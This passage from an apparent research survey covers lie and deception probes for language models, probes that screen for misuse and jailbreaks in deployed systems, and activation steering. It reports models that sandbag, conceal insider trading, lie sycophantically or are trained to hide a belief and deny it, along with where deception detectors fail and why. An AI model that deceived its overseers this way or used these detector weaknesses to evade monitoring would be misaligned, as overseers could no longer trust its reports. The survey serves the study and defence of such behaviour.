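City statements can't separate the first two columns, because the models get almost all the answers right. They also can't test for intention, because the model only reads the statements and doesn't assert anything.

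A model might also learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text, without the representation recording its own beliefs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared near other true statements, and false near false. Distinguishing the two kinds of text helped the model predict what came next. It first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. A direction that forms this way could represent the reliability of the surrounding text.

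Ying and colleagues tested whether probes detect lies or literal falsehoods. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements, and counted true statements as lies. A probe that detected literal falsehood would have an AUROC near 0 on these examples, while one that detected lies as defined here would be near 1. The probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably detect either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that truth, deception and lie probes also often failed when models played characters with false beliefs and wrote statements to match. Other tests showed that the probes were tracking correlated concepts.

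Even the people who design a test can find it difficult to establish what a model believes. To find sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked a model a science question with no context. They then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model could also switch because the claimed expertise had made it less sure, which would be a change of belief rather than a lie.

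The probes transferred better to these cases before the models were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original versions of both Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Whatever this behaviour should be called, a probe that works on one version of a model may not work on a later version.

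### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe for deception that other researchers have since tested widely. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilds the probe and gives the fullest account of its reliability. The training data combine instructions to be honest or deceptive with factual statements that stop five words early, and the probe learns from the last five tokens that remain. At test time, it scores a response by averaging over all the tokens the model wrote, excluding any written reasoning. Researchers set its threshold so that it flags 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

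The test scenarios in this research include a trading agent that conceals insider trading, a model that deliberately does badly on a test (*sandbagging*), and role-play. They are more realistic than lists of facts because the model writes its own responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. With the threshold set on whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The probe still contained a strong signal.

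Other results from 2025 were also discouraging. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found that lie detectors performed close to chance in many settings, and that Wang and colleagues found that probes of this type did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One possible explanation was that lie detection becomes harder as models improve.

Cooney and colleagues tested this on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly and used 64 prompts to make it lie, some through direct instructions and others through pressure or role-play. Four detectors, including the 2025 probe, did better on more capable models, with correlations between performance and capability of 0.41 to 0.71. But a prompted lie about trivia may be easy to detect because the model has just processed an instruction to lie.

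Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, made from two versions of Qwen, to hide something without being told to in the prompt. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée", and its written reasoning mentioned that the user was female. When asked whether it knew the user's gender, it answered that it did not. A model can learn to give a false answer without holding a different belief, so they checked for the hidden belief in the written reasoning and in new situations.

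The table uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that the detector does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Cooney and colleagues designed the follow-up probe, which reads the model's activation as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?"

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
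| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The 2025 probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still helped distinguish the trained lies from other responses, but a threshold set on ordinary requests barely did. The probe also did poorly when a prompt produced the same hidden behaviour, so training is not the main cause of its failure. It seems not to detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe did well when the behaviour was prompted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and got worse only after training.

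A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may help in an audit alongside other tools.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. AUROC can be high despite this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. False alarms also accumulate over turns. If errors on different turns are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn gives a 20-turn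 task an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

This test also provides little evidence about intention. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the records, but not an intention that left no trace in them.

### When deception is rare

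The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common deception is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million conversations, the numbers would be:

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2%, it would be about 1 in 138. By contrast, on a test set that is half deceptive, 95 of every 96 alarms would be correct.

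Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the few cases the probe still misses. A perfect detection rate would only raise the share of correct alarms to about 1 in 101. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% instead and the probe still caught 95% of cases, about half the alarms would be correct. But the results from *AgentDecept* show how quickly detection can fall at a stricter threshold. Measuring such a low rate also takes a lot of data, since 10,000 honest conversations would produce one false alarm on average.

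A second check on every alarm can solve the problem if it makes different mistakes from the probe. Suppose it also catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, with errors independent of the probe's. It would confirm about 90 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The probe is therefore much more useful for choosing what to examine next than for deciding whom to accuse.

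### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already use probes to detect when a user is asking for something harmful. This is easier than detecting a model's intention, because experts can label a request by reading it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The paper also cites two studies by Cunningham and colleagues (2025 and 2026) that found probes a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

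Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of running the system. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

Prompt length was the main difficulty. The training requests were short, but some real prompts include entire codebases, and the long test prompts drawn from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens misses a harmful request in such a prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −1. Using the highest token score instead finds the harmful part, but then a single harmless token with a high score can cause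 a false alarm.

The table shows this trade-off. One linear probe takes a plain average over the tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a running average that gives most weight to recent tokens. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the requests and classifies them.

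| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, ordinary long requests | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The most successful probe is therefore not linear. Training on long prompts gave Kramár and colleagues a similar result, but was 22 times as expensive. The problem may be less severe when a probe is used on text similar to its training data. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) classified harmful text with 96% to 99% accuracy in most categories, using two linear boundaries per category. But their training and test examples came from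 the same dataset, so these figures don't show how accurate the classifiers would be after a change like the one from short prompts to long ones.

Legitimate questions about security were harder to classify than ordinary requests. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short questions of this kind, such as one about how a past data breach happened, and Flash flagged 14.1%. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because ordinary traffic is much more common. If 1 in 10,000 short requests were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 1 in 78 of the selected probe's alarms would be correct, and about 1 in 34 of Flash's.

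Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in a *cascade*. The probe scores every request, lets through those below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to the language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either method alone. One version outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Developers also need to test separately how well such a system resists deliberate attempts to defeat it, because ordinary error rates don't measure this.

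## How well does adding a direction change behaviour?

In the broadest comparisons so far, adding a vector has worked less well than writing an instruction in the prompt. The effect also varies a great deal between concepts, prompts and models. Steering is harder than probing, because a probe only has to find a concept in an activation. When steering, the later layers must respond to the added vector as they would to the concept itself, and the rest of the output should stay the same.

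### From examples to a steering vector

Suppose we want a model to write more formally. We collect pairs of texts that differ in formality and little else, such as a formal and a casual answer to the same question, and take the difference in means of the model's activations at one layer:

$$v=\mathrm{mean}(h^+)-\mathrm{mean}(h^-).$$

Here $h^+$ stands for the activations on formal texts and $h^-$ for those on casual ones. While the model answers a new request, we replace each activation $h$ at that layer with $h+\alpha v$. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and a negative value should make the answer more casual.

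There is little theory to guide the choice of layer or $\alpha$, so researchers usually try several values and keep the best. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the tuning of $\alpha$ as ad hoc, and says that too small a value changes nothing while too large a value degrades the output. As with probes, the final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the layer or $\alpha$.

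That score has to measure damage to the answers as well as the target behaviour, because a model that answers every question by repeating "Dear Sir or Madam" is formal but useless. If the model has to choose between two answers, researchers can measure the difference between the answers' scores and define *steerability* as how fast that difference rises with $\alpha$. For free text, they usually ask another language model to judge the result.

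Researchers should also try other vectors of the same length, because testing only the right vector can make steering look specific to the task when it isn't. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this comparison with function vectors, the vectors for whole tasks mentioned earlier. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors had slightly larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67.

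### AxBench

For years researchers tested each steering method in its own set-up, and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argued in 2024 that nobody could tell how well the methods worked in other set-ups. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen methods on the same task. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder entries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and tested the methods at two layers in each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions.

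For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that worked the concept in. Another 72 responses, without the concept, came from the Gemma model itself. The steered model then answered ten ordinary requests at 14 different strengths. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the request ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

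$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that never touches on the concept scores nothing. Wu and colleagues used five of the requests to pick the best strength for each concept and the other five for the score.

Three of the methods train a vector by gradient descent. One uses the weights of a linear probe as the vector. Another, the supervised steering vector, is trained so that adding it makes the 72 example responses more probable. The third, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. For comparison, they also had a language model write a prompt for each concept, and they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the examples. LoRA and LoReFT are kinds of fine-tuning that use fewer computing resources. LoRA learns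 a small change to the weights, and LoReFT learns a small change to the activations.

The table averages the steering scores over the two layers of each model. The detection column gives the AUROC for recognising the concept in new text, averaged over both models.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
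| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder entry with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder entry that best detects the concept | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Prompting won, and its lead over steering was larger in the 9B model, because prompting improved with size while difference in means stayed where it was. Two methods based on principal component analysis averaged only 0.13 and 0.11. (Full fine-tuning covers just 20 concepts, for reasons of cost.)

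Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. The linear probe matched difference in means at detection but scored less than half as high at steering, which fits the earlier distinction between the vector for reading a concept and the vector for writing it. Likewise, choosing the autoencoder entry that best separated the labelled examples raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' weak results.

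Learning a direction by gradient descent improved steering only with the right objective. ReFT-r1's score was more than twice that of difference in means, but the supervised steering vector came last.

The set-up also disadvantaged difference in means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing the concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it, in response to different requests. The difference between the averages therefore includes any differences between the two models' writing. Better-matched pairs might have given a better vector.

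### What later methods changed

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with concepts from the same source. This time, another language model wrote both halves of each pair in response to the same request. They also ran many more tests for damage, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness.

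Some newer steering methods beat prompting on earlier benchmarks. When the longer list of side effects was included, none of them made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage overall. This result held for both models, though it depends partly on how the different kinds of damage are combined. One of the newer methods uses a learned gate to vary the steering strength from token to token. In the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2 and lowered other abilities by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Trained methods generally offered a better trade-off than difference in means and other methods that need no training. On requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the model often expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency suffered more.

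Yang and colleagues count LoReFT as a steering method, whereas Wu and colleagues counted it as fine-tuning. It changes activations while the model runs, so either label is defensible. If it counts as steering, then steering had already come close to prompting in the 2B model in 2025. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that, to a first approximation, a small change to the weights has the same effect as a suitable change to the activations, which makes steering and fine-tuning hard to separate. They also derive conditions under which steering can reproduce fine-tuning. Researchers can also steer by changing the weights directly. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then adds the difference between the two weight changes to the model. This often generalised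 further than steering activations.

Both benchmarks test whether a model can be made to bring up a topic or adopt a style, and instructions work well for that. The argument for steering is strongest where an instruction might fail. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a deceptive model, which may stay deceptive even when prompted to be honest. Neither benchmark tests such a case, so prompting's win on them is weak evidence that it would also beat steering there.

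Steering also works less well for precise targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering brought smaller and less consistent gains with detailed specifications than with broad targets.

Steering can have side effects other than lost fluency. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread effects that often ran in only one direction. Steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A. The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The result is still compatible with linear concepts, because the vectors that read a concept may differ from those that write it, in which case the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A are two separate dot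 products. Steering can also change how readily a chat model refuses requests, so safety is worth testing even when the target behaviour is unrelated to it.

### The same vector on different prompts

Steering can work on average yet have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that success depended mostly on the dataset, and that largely the same datasets were steerable in two different models. Vectors also transferred better between prompts if the model already behaved similarly on both. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

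Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed. The 2026 follow-up on 36 datasets, described earlier, found the same problem.

Adding a vector after the last layer shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt, so the variation between prompts must come from the layers after the steered one, whose response to the same vector depends on the prompt.

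Some of the failures are predictable. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between the texts in each training pair point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The steering vector is their mean, (2, 0), and their average cosine with it is 0.97. The differences (3, 4) and (1, −4) give the same steering vector, but their average cosine with it is only 0.42, so it describes neither pair well.

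Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this and three other predictors on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. The correlation hardly changed when they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

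Vector length could explain part of this. A longer $v$ raises the ratio and, unless all the vectors have the same length, also pushes activations further for the same $\alpha$. But agreement between pairs, which ignores length, predicted steerability almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how close the estimated vector came to that direction, and was nearly unrelated to how much the other features overlapped. This suggests that many steering vectors fail because they are poor estimates. The tests on real data all used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether vectors with a high ratio degrade free text.

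The effect of steering can depend as much on the model as on the prompt. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that earlier researchers had tried on a handful of models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The results varied substantially between models. Only some of these results apply to steering vectors, because one of the methods, DoLa, contrasts predictions from a model's early and late layers and doesn't add a vector.

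### Do larger models resist steering?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that steering with single vectors may fail in more capable models. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the output becomes incoherent. The post predicts that the range of usable strengths between these will shrink to nothing.

The post supports this with a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The aim was to make the models say that the caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a single sentence, and five simple Python questions were used to measure the damage. Small models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tested on only the three smallest models, the usable range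 of steering strengths was again narrower for larger models.

This is a hard test for steering, as the post acknowledges. Larger models may store a well-known fact in more places, which would make the fact harder to override but would not make the models' tone or style harder to steer. The vector also came from only one pair of words. A commenter who steers with a trained method that works through the weights reported no clear limit across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

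Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two OLMo models in 16 combinations of dataset and method. The 7B model steered significantly better in eight and the 32B model in two. In the Kozlowski and Boutyline study described earlier, steering also changed the 70B model's behaviour less than the 3B model's. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering improved with size in the small Pythia models. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect more than tripled, though both levelled off after 2.8 billion. In AxBench, difference in means did equally well at both model sizes tested.

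*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) fits a curve to the decline,

$$y=0.081+2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $y$ is the best effect at any strength and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Llama 2 comes in only those three sizes, and the formula has three adjustable constants, so it would fit almost any three values that fall and then level off. The drop from 7 to 13 billion may be real, but the curve is no basis for predicting what happens in other models.

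Larger models sometimes openly correct themselves while being steered, but too rarely to explain a general decline in steering's effects. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question while the steering was still on. It did so openly in only 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often.

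Poor calibration is the other obvious explanation, since the same $\alpha$ has a weaker effect in a model with longer activations. The Llama 2 and caracara tests both tried a range of strengths, and comparing models at their best strength corrects for this. It doesn't correct for a badly chosen layer, a poorly estimated vector, or a larger model that needs changes at several layers. More elaborate methods can still have some effect at this scale. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which adjusts selected components by different amounts, raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on three question sets by 0.6 to 1.8 points. These gains are small, partly because the model already scored 98.6% on one of the sets.

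The evidence suggests that crude vectors often work less well in larger models, especially when they push against something the model has learned well. It doesn't yet show that steering in general becomes less effective as models grow. The largest model in these tests has 70 billion parameters, and its latest version dates from December 2024, so these tests are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

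### A weight edit that amounts to steering

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that one language model had repaired another by editing its weights. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, better at mathematics. Astra could inspect the weights and run the model a limited number of times, but could not train it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

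*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra edited Qwen's weights using a "loop direction". Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. It ran them through Qwen, took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of text, and scaled it to length 1 to get the loop direction $u$. Then, in each of two layers, it changed the vectors that 64 neurons write into the residual stream. If those neurons together had been adding $a$ units of $u$ at some token, they now added $-5a$.

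The edited model therefore behaves as if someone had added $-6a\,u$ to the activation. This is ordinary steering, except that the strength depends on $a$, which varies with what the model is processing. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured how much these neurons write along $u$. In the first of the two layers, the average was 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on text that finished properly. The edit multiplies both by six, so the push was about 0.59 on looping text, where it was needed, and still about 0.38 on the rest.

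Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, also identify the edit as context-dependent steering. They conclude that Astra had applied a known technique and had not found a new way to program networks. They improved the edit by keeping $u$ and training the part that sets its strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own output. The gap was smaller in Barry's version, which scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from Qwen's own reasoning.

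The choice of direction clearly mattered. Barry reports that on practice problems the unedited model scored about 9%, a random direction gave 12.5%, and removing $u$ from everything the two layers wrote gave 33%. But most of the gain came from removing an obstacle, since Qwen got 41.0% on MATH-500 without any edit when Syed switched off its long reasoning before each answer. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the same approach raised the score of a Gemma model that seldom loops from 6.8% to only 7.7% at best. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of test runs, and with a budget of 25 runs instead of 50, the edited model scored just 14.1%.

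Syed also used ordinary gradient descent to train a tiny share of Qwen's weights. Most of the change fell on channels whose values hardly vary between tokens, so editing them adds nearly the same vector at every token. When Syed trained only four such channels, replacing the edit with three fixed steering vectors gave about the same accuracy. Adding this near-constant vector made Qwen finish early. When answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, an edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. With 32,000 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7% and Astra's scored 52.1%. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit to Astra's at half strength gave 62.2%.

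## Does scaling or adding directions scale or add meanings?

People who steer a model usually assume that a longer vector gives more of the same behaviour, and that adding two vectors gives both behaviours. These assumptions are practical versions of Olah's two tenets, intensity as scaling and composition as addition. In November 2026, Hewitt reported vectors for which both assumptions fail. Other researchers have found directions that behave more predictably, at least over a limited range of strengths.

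### One direction, four tasks

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector $v$ and four strengths for it, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1v$ to the activations steered the model towards one task and no other, adding $\alpha_2v$ steered it towards a second, and so on. The tasks were ordinary steering goals, and the language models were widely used ones. One task was to respond with negative sentiment to requests such as describing a weekly trip to the corner shop, and another language model judged the responses.

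The training objective had a likelihood term, which favoured vectors that made example responses more probable. It also had a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such a penalty normally keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original model's.

The vector $\alpha_2v$ produced a different behaviour from $\alpha_1v$. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of its meaning, $\alpha_2v$ would have produced a stronger or weaker form of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. The sum should have produced the first two tasks together if adding vectors combined their meanings.

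These results show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are. A vector in a model like Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and gradient descent adjusted them to meet a handful of conditions. A similar search could probably also find vectors that scale and add well. The experiments still refute the claim that every direction has one meaning, so testing a direction at one strength doesn't establish what it will do at another.

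### How a model could produce these results

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, another of Hewitt's notes, explains why a vector $v$ added at one layer of a transformer need not pass through the later layers unchanged. People sometimes infer that it will, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. But each later layer computes that output from the altered activation, using feed-forward networks and normalisation steps that are not linear. The activation ten layers later is therefore not the original activation plus $v$, or even plus some simple function of $v$. An added vector is guaranteed to have a linear effect on the log-odds only if it is added after the last layer.

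Three neurons are enough to make a behaviour appear at one strength of a direction and disappear at a higher one. Suppose they take the strength $x$ as input and output $\max(0,x-0.5)$, $\max(0,x-1)$ and $\max(0,x-1.5)$. If the next layer adds the first and third outputs and subtracts twice the second, the result is 0.5 at $x=1$ but zero at 0, 2 and 3. Similar groups of neurons could respond at other strengths.

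But a perfectly linear model could also produce the first result if the four tasks compete. In the invented example below, each task's score rises linearly with the strength, ordinary behaviour always scores 0, and the model does whichever scores highest.

| Strength | Task A: $2\alpha-1$ | Task B: $4\alpha-4$ | Task C: $6\alpha-9$ | Task D: $8\alpha-16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 | −8 |
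| 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 | **16** |

Each task has the highest score at one strength, although every score keeps rising. The second result can arise in the same way. Suppose one vector adds 2 to A's score and 1.5 to C's, and another adds 2 to B's and 1.5 to C's. Alone, the first vector makes the model do A and the second makes it do B. Their sum adds 2 each to A and B but 3 to C, so the model does C.

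This explanation works only if the tasks exclude one another. A response can't be both positive and negative overall, but it can be both negative and in French. If tasks can occur together, a linear model should show several of them at higher strengths. A researcher could also compare each task with ordinary behaviour. In the table, the odds of A against ordinary behaviour keep rising with strength, whereas the corresponding odds for the three neurons rise and then fall. Hewitt takes the results as evidence of highly non-linear processing. Whichever explanation is right, the results are equally surprising to someone who is only trying to control a model.

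### Are the vectors natural?

One objection is that gradient descent was used to find vectors with an odd effect, and these vectors may lie in parts of activation space that no ordinary text reaches. Olah's tenets are about how a model represents features in its own activations. If the model never adds $v$ itself, the effects of adding $v$ at four lengths are weak evidence about how the model represents sentiment.

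Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are not clearly more natural. Difference in means relies on averages, and in high-dimensional spaces an average can be unlike any of the vectors that went into it. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.1. Hewitt also argues that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better and do less damage, and asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

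The point about averages seems right, but a vector can steer well without being one that the model uses. In a 2024 post, jacob g w reported finding multiple steering vectors in one language model that cause very similar behaviours. At most a few of them could be the model's own representation of the behaviour. Learned vectors also don't always steer better, since some in AxBench did worse than difference in means.

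*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a steering vector captures besides its concept. The method is to plant an irrelevant topic and calculate the cosine between the resulting vector and the topic's direction. A natural vector in Olah's sense should have a cosine near zero, unless the model itself links the topic with the concept.

One possible definition of naturalness uses the range of ordinary activations. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the model's activations on a large sample of ordinary text. The probe $w=\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the one that responds most strongly to $v$ relative to its usual variation. Adding $\alpha v$ moves its reading by

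$$\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

standard deviations, a number that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If all four of Hewitt's strengths kept the reading within the range found in ordinary text, the objection would lose much of its force. If they moved it by 30 standard deviations, the objection would look much stronger. Difference-in-means vectors should face the same test, because at the strengths people use they might fail it too. Passing would still not be conclusive. If activations for the months lie on a circle, the centre of the circle is well within the usual range of every probe, yet no month is there.

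Researchers would learn more by choosing the vectors before looking for odd behaviour. They could compute difference-in-means vectors for a few hundred concepts, add each vector at many strengths and in many pairs, and score every output for all the concepts. Measuring how often an unrelated behaviour takes over would show how much this problem matters in practice.

### Orderly responses within a range

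Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran part of such a test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with difference-in-means vectors for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model agree more often would not score well.

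They also put up to 128 examples of answers in the persona's style into the prompt. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their model of the results is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\alpha+gN^{k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $g$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. The exponent $k$ is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Steering and examples contribute separate terms, and the steering term is linear in $\alpha$.

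Behaviour can change suddenly even when log-odds rise linearly with steering strength. If $b$ is −4 and $a$ is 2, with no examples, strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give log-odds of −4, −2, 0 and 2, or probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Steering also changes how many examples the model needs to reach a given probability. If $g$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.5, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples without steering, but after 4 at a strength of 1. This matters for *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers.

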